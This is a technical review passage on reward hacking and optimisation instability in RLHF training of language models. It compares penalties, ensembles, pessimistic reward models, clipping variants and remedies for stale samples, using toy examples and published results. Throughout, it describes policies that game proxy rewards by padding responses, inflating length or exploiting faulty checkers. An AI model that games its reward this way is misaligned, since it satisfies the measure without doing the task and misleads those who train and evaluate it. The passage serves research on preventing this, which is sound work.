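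Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the resulting method's worst-case guarantee weak. They instead work out the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation and train the policy against that. Their bound matches the actual change exactly in both toy cases. But they too must choose a value for the correlation. They train policies with several values, keep the one with the best worst-case result, and acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the value.

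Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's loss contains the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π₀. Their method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, which amounts to using the chi-squared and KL penalties together. The KL penalty is necessary because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero, as it does for the plain response above, and DPO's derivation does not hold at zero.

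If rewards lie between 0 and R, χPO's target policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL regularisation. For R = 3 and β = 0.5, these factors are 7 and 403. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy that the comparison data covers well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data covers the worst-covered policy it could choose. The best β again depends on unknown quantities.

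The measured benefits are much smaller than one might expect from the theory. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94 over five runs, against 16.81 for KL. This gap could easily be chance, since the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, but the chi-squared runs varied less and the penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of χPO, which scored 39.2% on summaries, against 38.8% for DPO. On film reviews, where the task was to write positive text and the true reward was known, χPO scored lower than DPO, at 92.8% against 95.0%.

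Laidlaw and colleagues saw larger gains in simulated control tasks, but most of these came from a different change, which was to penalise differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in the actions it takes. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, small changes in dose led to very different blood sugar levels, and training with a penalty on actions alone failed to improve on the initial policy. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single response, but it could matter for agents that act over many steps.

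### Averaging, minimising and subtracting uncertainty

Other remedies leave the penalty alone and change the score. An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, and disagreement among them suggests that some of them are guessing. Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles against overoptimisation in RLHF for language models. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and tested three ways of combining the scores:

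- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true reward. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. The mean overoptimised when labels were flipped. All three raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no visible loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2.

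Five reward models take more compute to train and run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three output layers to one shared network and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Treat the score of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

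r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p)} = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The algebra is the same as for RLHF's exact solution with the sign of the reward reversed, so the adversary's best choice is Q ∝ p·exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low scores. r̃ approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the minimum as β falls to zero and the adversary becomes unrestrained. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

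Suppose that four of five reward models give the padded response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it 0.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.40 | 2.40 | Uncertainty doesn't matter |
| Mean − variance/(2β) | 1.68 | −0.48 | Uncertainty is normally distributed |
| Exact formula | 1.43 | 0.40 | The five scores represent the real uncertainty |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | The most critical model is right |

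At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives a score below that of every model in the ensemble, which no weighting of the five models could justify. This happens because the scores are skewed and the penalty assumes they are symmetrical. The exact formula avoids this problem, but one very low score can dominate it when β is small. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71%.

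β controls the adversary in this derivation and the policy in the RLHF objective. Hahami and colleagues set the two values equal for simplicity and note that they need not be. They also show that pessimism doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. Under a standard Bayesian treatment without an adversary, uncertainty raises the score, to 2.79 in this example at β = 1. The case for pessimism depends on the policy seeking out overrated responses. The paper is purely theoretical, so it explains what the rules assume but doesn't test which works best.

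All of these rules fail when the reward models share an error. If all five gave the padded response a 3, the variance would be zero and every rule would return 3. This is a real risk when the models learn from the same comparisons, because changing the seed adds no evidence about padding. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles shared errors, and in which taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. In Liu and colleagues' language-model experiment, an ensemble improved only slightly on the initial model's true reward.

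Using the lowest score from several reward models can also be too cautious, because one model that underrates a good response is enough to suppress it. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) therefore optimises a weighted average of two objectives, one using the most confident estimate of the reward and the other using the worst case. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, this mixture found the best policy where a single reward model did not, but the weight has to be tuned.

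### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble notices an overrated response only if its members happen to disagree. Xu and colleagues instead look for overrated responses and lower their scores before the policy trains. Training a policy and a reward model against each other is usually unstable, since each keeps changing the other's objective. They avoid this by using best-of-n sampling in place of a trained policy. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to minimise

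(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + w · L(r)

where L(r) is the usual loss on human comparisons and w is its weight. The first part lowers the scores of whichever responses the reward model currently ranks highest. The second part resists this wherever human choices support those scores.

In the toy example, the padded response wins every best-of-n selection that includes it. Few comparisons involve it, so PET could lower its score without fitting the comparison data much worse. Nearly half the comparisons are between a plain and a good response, and these would keep the good response's score above the plain one's.

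Xu and colleagues used n = 64 during fine-tuning in their main experiment. With best-of-64 sampling, the judge preferred the pessimistic reward model's summaries to human ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
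| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but it did not produce clearly better summaries, since 40.8% and 40.2% are practically the same. The results also show that a policy can move very far from the initial model without getting worse, so a large KL divergence is only a warning sign. On film reviews, PPO with the pessimistic reward model did clearly better, scoring 98.3% against 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO. All these results come from small models on two narrow tasks.

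The table also contains an example of excess pessimism. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model cut the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, because the penalty excluded good policies that the reward model had already scored as safe. PET itself can also be too pessimistic. It would lower the score of an excellent response that labellers rarely saw, just as it does for the padded response, because the comparisons contain too little evidence to show that it is good. Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore covers only policies that the data represents well. New comparisons could distinguish the two responses, but using them would require retraining the reward model.

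### Updates can still be too large or too noisy

All these remedies change the score or the policy that training aims for, but none controls how the optimiser gets there. If a pessimistic reward model scores the padded response correctly, the toy example has no reward error left. Yet in groups of four, the advantage GRPO gives a good response still ranges from 0, when the other three are also good, to 1.73, when they are all plain.

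GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so halving every score leaves the advantages unchanged and doesn't make the updates smaller.

The chi-squared penalty can even add noise. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it appears on average once in a thousand samples, and each time it brings a penalty of about 1,000β. Huang and colleagues clip the corresponding term in χPO's loss. This limits the effect of extreme ratios between the policy's probabilities and the initial model's, but the policy can still move far from the current model in a single update.

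## Unstable policy optimisation and the remedies aimed at it alone

Optimisation is unstable when policy updates swing, diverge or stall because of how the algorithm computes them. This can happen even if every reward is correct. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this instability with 1,460 mathematics problems that their initial model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should have approached 100% accuracy. Several existing algorithms collapsed, even though a program checked the answers and there was no learned reward to exploit.

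### Forms of instability and their signs

Instability takes several forms, which often occur together.

| Form | What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized updates | One batch moves the policy too far from the current model | The KL divergence between successive policies spikes |
| Noisy advantages | The estimates depend heavily on which responses the model happened to sample | The size of the gradient jumps from step to step |
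| Bad value model | Predicted values don't follow a response's real prospects | Predictions disagree with the success rate of many completions of the same partial response |
| Stale samples | An older model generated the responses, so the probability ratios vary widely | The effective sample size falls |
| One score for every token | Good and bad parts of a response get the same credit | The objective oscillates, and longer responses produce larger gradients |
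| Loss of variety | The policy concentrates on a few responses | Entropy falls quickly |

The gradient is the direction of change in the policy's weights that raises the objective fastest, and its size shows how strongly a batch would move those weights. The KL divergence in the first row compares successive policies rather than the policy with the initial model.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's responses are:

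H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

Entropy is 0.72 for the toy example's initial model and zero for a policy that always gives the same response. Low entropy can stall training. If one response has a probability of 0.99, about 96% of groups of four contain only that response, so every advantage in those groups is zero. In coverage collapse, good responses become too rare to sample, so the policy can no longer learn from them.

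None of these signs detects reward hacking. The hacked policy at β = 0.5 pads 54% of the time, yet its entropy is 0.90, higher than the initial model's.

### Clipping, one token at a time

PPO's main defence against oversized updates is clipping. For one token, with ε = 0.2, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. PPO then takes the smaller of the two products.

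| Advantage A | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped ratio × A | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Probability rises |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Probability rises |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | Probability falls |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Probability falls |

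Clipping makes a difference in only two of the six rows. In both, the ratio has already passed a limit in the direction that increases the objective, so moving it further brings no additional increase. In two other rows, the ratio is inside the limits. In the remaining two, it is outside the limits on the wrong side, because a token with a positive advantage has become less likely or one with a negative advantage has become more likely. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. PPO keeps the gradient in these two rows so that training can reverse the change.

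Clipping also has no effect on the first update on a fresh batch, because every ratio is then 1. The size of that update depends on the advantages and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. In later updates, a token's ratio can still move past the clipping limit, because clipping removes only that token's gradient and the gradients from other tokens still change the shared weights.

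In the last row of the table, the gradient can grow in proportion to ρ without limit. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can compute different probabilities from identical weights. If the first gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the second gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. If the response also scored badly, that one token produces a huge gradient because of a numerical error. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem and recommends discarding the whole response when any of its tokens differs too much between the two programs.

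### Limiting how much probability moves

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far beyond the clipping limit, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. In their second example, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. This moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the limit. Clipping therefore slows learning about rare tokens and permits large changes to common ones.

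Total variation measures the amount of probability that moves. It is half the sum of the absolute changes over all possible next tokens:

D = ½ Σ |π(token) − πₜ(token)|

The reason to limit it comes from trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor from 2015. An algorithm estimates the benefit of an update from the current model's responses, and this estimate is reliable only for policies close to that model, the "trust region". For responses of up to T tokens and rewards between −ξ and ξ, Qi and colleagues prove that

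true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

where D is the largest total variation at any point in a response. With 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, a D of just 0.001 makes the last term about 2, which is as large as any possible improvement. The guarantee explains why limiting divergence should help, but the limits that people use in practice are far too loose for it to apply.

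*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) directly limits the KL divergence between the current and updated models, which takes too much computation for large models. The penalty version of PPO instead subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the objective, and adjusts the multiple to keep the divergence near a target. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but sets the limits for each token based on its probability. *TROLL* (2025) projects updated distributions that fall outside the trust region back to its edge, which preserves a gradient where clipping would remove it.

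Qi and colleagues' own, simpler method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), removes a token's gradient when the token's probability has already moved by more than a threshold δ, often 0.2, in the direction the advantage favours. The change matters most for rare responses. If each toy response were a single token, PPO would stop raising the padded response's probability at 0.012 on the first batch, while DPPO would let it reach 0.21.

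### The 0.5% of updates behind a collapse

Qi and colleagues used their set of solvable problems to find out which updates cause collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in rounds, each time sampling eight responses to each of 64 problems and making four updates on those responses. They started with an algorithm that places no limit on updates. Training collapsed, and they then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise it.

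Blocking updates for tokens in below-average responses whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to prevent training from collapsing. The blocked updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.8, training still collapsed. They suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability can damage what it has already learned.

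The researchers changed only the blocking rule, so the result is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between large updates and falling rewards would be. However, the result comes from one small model, and they used low-precision arithmetic to expose numerical problems.

The experiment also showed that stability depends on which probabilities the distance is measured from. Many programs recompute the current model's probabilities with the training software and measure from those. Qi and colleagues found that this made even their stable method collapse, because it ignores the gap between the training and generation software. Measuring from the probabilities recorded during generation kept training stable and, by their estimate, reduces training compute by about 25%.

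Five larger mathematics experiments compared DPPO with GRPO on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one. Part of the advantage probably comes from rare tokens, because removing GRPO's clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made it learn considerably faster in a separate test. The tokens that clipping affected most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter for reasoning.

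### Bad value models and group baselines

In the simplest setting, with one reward at the end of the response, PPO's advantage for a token is that reward minus the value model's prediction just before the token. Any error in the prediction makes the advantage wrong by the same amount.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, checked these predictions by completing partial solutions many times and counting how often the answer was right. In one solution, the false claim that an equation had a single root cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the value model predicted a rise of 4 points. Throughout training, the value model did no better than chance at predicting whether the next stretch of a solution would help or hurt. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint evaluated and 45.9% at the last.

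The earlier *VinePPO* (2024) also found that value models performed poorly, and replaced them with repeated completions during training. This gives unbiased estimates but requires generating many more responses. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the value model reason in text before giving an estimate.

Wang and colleagues keep an ordinary value model but change what it outputs. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the value of a partial response is its probability of success. Write the odds of success as that probability divided by the probability of failure. Bayes' rule then gives

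log odds after a token = log odds before it + log[P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

The new value model outputs one increment per token, adds them up and converts the total back into a probability. It learns from final outcomes alone, so it needs no extra labels. Average scores on mathematics were 7.0 points higher than with ordinary PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter one. But when the researchers held the policy fixed and compared value models trained with the same loss, the new design predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for the other. An improvement this small may not explain the large gains in scores. The derivation also requires a reward of 0 or 1, which a learned reward model doesn't give.

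GRPO and RLOO avoid value-model errors by using group averages instead, but these averages are noisy. In the toy example, the average of four scores typically differs from the true average of 0.42 by about 0.28, and the average of 64 scores by about 0.07. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify errors in the reward.

### Sharing one score among many tokens

Another drawback of group baselines is that every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a solution goes wrong in its last line, the correct steps before it are penalised as much as the mistake. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that this problem destabilises RLHF even with a value model, because an inaccurate value model leaves most tokens with advantages of the same sign. The tokens' updates then add up, and longer responses produce larger gradients unless the program averages over tokens.

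Splitting the score more finely isn't automatically better. The reward model judges only whole responses, so any division among tokens is partly guesswork. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the score among sentences first. They delete single words from each sentence, measure how the reward model's score changes, and use the results to set each sentence's share. A small network then divides that share among the sentence's tokens. If w is a token's share and w̄ the average share, its advantage is

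A_token = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w/w̄)]

where A is the response's advantage and λ sets how much the shares matter. The clip function stops a few tokens from dominating.

The researchers tested this on Gemma-2-9B with a learned reward model and a dataset of human preferences. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average change in PPO's objective between checkpoints fell from 0.0113 to 0.0010. The reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.013, are larger than this difference, so the drop may not reflect a real improvement. A stress test with a higher learning rate gave clearer support for the intermediate sentence-level step, because dividing the score directly among tokens made the policy drift from the reference model fastest.

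A language-model judge rated the new method's responses better than ordinary PPO's in about 53% of comparisons and worse in 36.5%. Late in training, however, the new method's policy was further from the reference model than ordinary PPO's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct the reward model. If a padded response scores 3, dividing that score only determines which of its sentences get the credit.

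### Stale samples

Generating long responses is slow, and hardware sits idle if training has to wait for each batch. Many developers therefore generate and train at the same time, so the responses in a batch may come from a model several updates old. The usual correction is to weight each response by its probability ratio, w = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), where π_old is the model that generated the response.

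This correction is right on average but can be extremely noisy. The weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens in the response, so small differences compound. If every token in a 500-token response is 1% more likely under the policy than under the old model, the weight is about 145. A few such responses can determine the whole update.

The effective sample size measures how badly this has happened:

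ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is only 1.7.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tracked the effective sample size while training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. It declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence between the generating model and the policy spiked and accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same order with a smaller model on school-level problems, so effective sample size can serve as an early warning.

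Their remedy has two parts. The first reduces the learning rate η when the effective sample size is low:

η_new = η · √(ESS with stale samples / ESS with fresh samples)

If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its normal value, the learning rate halves. The second part chooses the baseline that makes the gradient least noisy:

b = Σ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖²Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖²

Rᵢ is a response's reward, and ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of the gradient of its log probability. When one response has by far the largest weight and gradient, b is close to that response's own reward. Its advantage is therefore close to zero, and it can no longer dominate the update. A direct implementation would need two passes through the model to compute the gradients. Huang and colleagues use a single pass, which adds 19% to the time per step and 14% to memory use.

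The table compares the method with ordinary training on fresh samples.

| Task | Maximum age of samples, in updates | Accuracy, fresh | Accuracy, stale | GPU hours, fresh | GPU hours, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

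Accuracy was about the same, and training used far fewer resources. In the last row, part of the saving comes from stopping after 220 steps instead of 300. Training also stayed stable with samples up to 128 updates old, whereas most older methods collapsed at 12 updates in a test on school-level problems.

The older methods mostly cap or discard extreme weights. Huang and colleagues found that capping a whole response's weight at 8 delayed collapse longer than the other capping and discarding rules they tried, and kept this cap in their own method. Qi and colleagues found that capping hastened collapse, but they capped the ratios of single tokens at 3, which systematically weakens the gradients of rare tokens. The two results may therefore be compatible.

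A high effective sample size doesn't mean that an update is good. Fresh samples all have a weight of 1, so their effective sample size is the highest possible, however wrong their scores are.

### Replacing the clip with a smooth penalty

Clipping switches a token's gradient off abruptly. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace it with a penalty that grows gradually. Clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO) maximises

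ρA − (|A|/2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

For A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of CFPO's objective falls from 1 at ρ = 1 to 0.5 at ρ = 1.1, zero at ρ = 1.2 and −1.5 at ρ = 1.5. PPO's slope is 1 up to ρ = 1.2 and zero beyond it. Both objectives therefore reach their maximum at ρ = 1.2, but CFPO's slope shrinks as the ratio approaches this limit and pulls the ratio back if it overshoots.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty, averaged over the current model's tokens, is a chi-squared divergence weighted by the size of the advantages. The penalty measures distance from the current model, unlike the chi-squared remedy for reward hacking.

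Yao and colleagues also point out that CFPO's penalty, which is meant to smooth training, can produce a very large correction when a rare token becomes much more likely. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage rises from 0.001 to 0.1, its ratio is 100, and CFPO multiplies its ordinary gradient by 1 − 99/0.2 = −494. Their alternative replaces |ρ − 1| with the change in probability, which can't exceed 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the same token's gradient is multiplied by about 0.5.

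Çağatan and colleagues first compared CFPO with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable answers, using models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They made training harder by reusing each batch up to 16 times. With the two smaller models, GRPO collapsed at eight uses, while CFPO broke down at 16 with the smallest and stayed stable throughout with the middle one. With the largest model, both methods broke down at 16 uses. CFPO was stable at every size when training started from instruction-tuned models. Both methods had similar accuracy on competition problems, but two of the CFPO models did worse on school-level problems, often because they left answers unfinished or switched language.

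The second experiment used a learned reward model to train Llama3-8B with RLOO's advantages, two responses per prompt and standard settings. The only change was replacing the clipped objective with CFPO. With clipping, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, and response length grew with it. With CFPO, the reward rose more slowly and steadily, response length stayed stable, and the KL divergence between successive policies remained under control.

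| Model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Instruction following | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 5.2% | 3.5% | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| RLOO with clipping | 7.3% | 18.2% | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| RLOO with clipping, no KL penalty | 8.2% | 16.4% | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 11.3% | 17.1% | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 11.6% | 16.1% | 54.2 | 57.2 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed competitor. Clipping has a slightly higher raw win rate, but CFPO is 3 to 4 points ahead after adjustment for length. CFPO also lost much less of the initial model's ability to follow precise instructions. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that CFPO reduces the exploitation of length, and the stable response lengths support this conclusion. But CFPO's raw win rate is well above its adjusted one, so length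 probably accounts for some of its gains.

### Smaller steps towards the same policy

The remedies for instability limit how far, or how erratically, the policy moves in each update. They don't change the reward model's errors or the penalty on distance from the initial model, so the policy that maximises the training objective stays the same. In the toy example at β = 0.5, the padded response takes at least 22 steps to reach its final probability of 54% if each step can raise that probability by at most 20% of its current value, and at least 202 steps if the limit is 2%. The final average true reward is −0.15 in both cases.

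Most of the experiments on stability can show that a method prevents collapse, but not what happens when the reward is wrong. Huang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues in their main experiments, and Çağatan and colleagues in the first half of their study all used tasks with checkable answers, so hacking of a learned reward played little part in their results.

Qi and colleagues did run one such test, training a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO had a proxy reward of 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO, and a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 80.9%, compared with 77.1%. By step 450, DPPO's proxy reward had risen to 70.3. The researchers reported the results from step 150 because later checkpoints had higher rewards but did worse on AlpacaEval, which they attribute to reward hacking. DPPO, the more stable algorithm, was better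 at raising the proxy reward, but it kept raising it after this stopped improving the model.

A method that only slows training can still produce a better model if training ends at a fixed step, for the same reason that early stopping helps. This could explain CFPO's results, since its reward rose more gradually and the published scores compare finished runs. To find out whether CFPO reduces reward hacking or only delays it, researchers would have to compare it with its baseline at the same proxy reward or the same divergence from the initial model.

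## How the two problems affect each other

Reward hacking and unstable optimisation can each occur without the other, but they can also make each other worse. Remedies for one may interfere with remedies for the other.

### Each problem on its own

Best-of-n sampling can hack a reward even though it never updates the policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter model and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy on school-level mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On harder reasoning questions it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

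Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, isolated the cause by building the error into the scores. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. The average true reward of the selected response eventually declined as n grew.

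Optimisation can also fail when the reward is perfect. The simplest policy has one adjustable weight per response, and a gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a probability of 0.20, a slightly worse one has 0.60, and the remaining 0.20 is spread across thousands of worthless responses. One step with a learning rate of 1 has the following effect.

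| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.20 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.052 | −1.7% |
| Second best | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.096 | +2.8% |
| Worthless, together | 0.20 | 0 | −0.74 | about 0 for each | −6.6% |

The best response has the largest advantage but becomes rarer, because the second-best one is three times as common and gains more weight. The average reward still rises, from 0.74 to 0.75.

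*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this coverage collapse in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, using the true reward and exact gradients. In the task it constructs, the initial model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. The updates then become tiny, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. Best-of-n sampling solves the same task with a handful of samples. The task is artificial, but it proves that the collapse can happen without a wrong reward or a noisy gradient.

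### Noisy rewards and unstable updates

Errors in the reward can disturb the updates most directly through GRPO's division by the standard deviation, for example when a reward model gives four responses nearly identical scores.

| Score | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.53 | −0.013 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −1.07 | −0.027 |
| 1.04 | 1.60 | 0.040 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.05 between the top and bottom scores means people would choose the top response 51% of the time. GRPO pushes the two responses apart as hard as if the four scores were 0, 1, −1 and 4, a gap of 5, for which the formula gives 99%. A reward model's typical error is probably well above 0.05, given how often human labellers disagree. If so, which response GRPO reinforces depends largely on that error.

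*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits each score into true quality and random noise. Standardising the scores gives every prompt the same total variance, so the effect of the noise depends on its share of that variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes up 1% of the variance when the standard deviation of true quality is 1, and 96% when it is 0.02. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a corresponding lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate. For a given amount of noise, the bound quadruples when the variance of a prompt's scores falls to a quarter of its original value.

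A single large reward error can also give a good answer a negative advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. The good answer then gets an advantage of −0.15, and the long one gets +1.66.

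*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no standardised advantage can exceed √(G − 1) for a group of G responses, which is 1.73 when G is 4. As one score in a group of four grows without limit, its advantage approaches 1.73 and the other three advantages approach −0.58, whatever the quality of those responses. Standardising therefore limits how strongly an extreme score can push the policy, but it also erases the differences between the other responses' advantages.

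Dropping the division helps in some settings. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropping it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a learned reward model from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change made little difference on mathematics problems with exactly checked answers, as one would expect if the division mainly amplifies noise.

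However, the division is also useful. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that it acts as an adaptive step size. *GDPO* (2026) tested removing it while training models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, the models never learned the format, and the share of correctly formatted answers was zero, compared with 76% when it was kept.

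Noisy updates don't necessarily make training collapse. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, mostly for tasks with checkable answers, and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts, and over many prompts these pushes largely cancel. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, the average learning signal shrinks by the factor

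J = 1 − a − b

but keeps its direction as long as J is positive. In one experiment they cite, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards.

Tolerance of wrong rewards varies widely. A Llama model in the same review collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J = 0.4 should only have slowed learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that one model tolerated 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science but got worse with 50% wrong labels on graph problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found little loss from 10% noise when it affected whole groups of responses. However, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels.

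Errors that the policy can trigger are more dangerous because they push training in the same direction every time. When a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a language-model judge sometimes approved empty answers, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. In these cases, reward hacking makes the policy's answers too similar for the optimiser to learn from.

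Remedies for instability can also reduce the damage from wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments without clipping in which randomly reversing rewards lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. In a short follow-up test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under this noise by about 6 points. Clipping may help less with learned reward models, because their errors tend to be systematic, such as favouring longer responses, rather than random.

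### The best reward model depends on the optimiser

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy badly, as the toy example shows. The first row of the table shows the original reward model, which overrates padding. The second row shows one that ranks all three responses correctly but leaves only small gaps between their scores.

| Scores for plain, good and padded | True reward, exact solution at β = 1 | True reward, best-of-64 |
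|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

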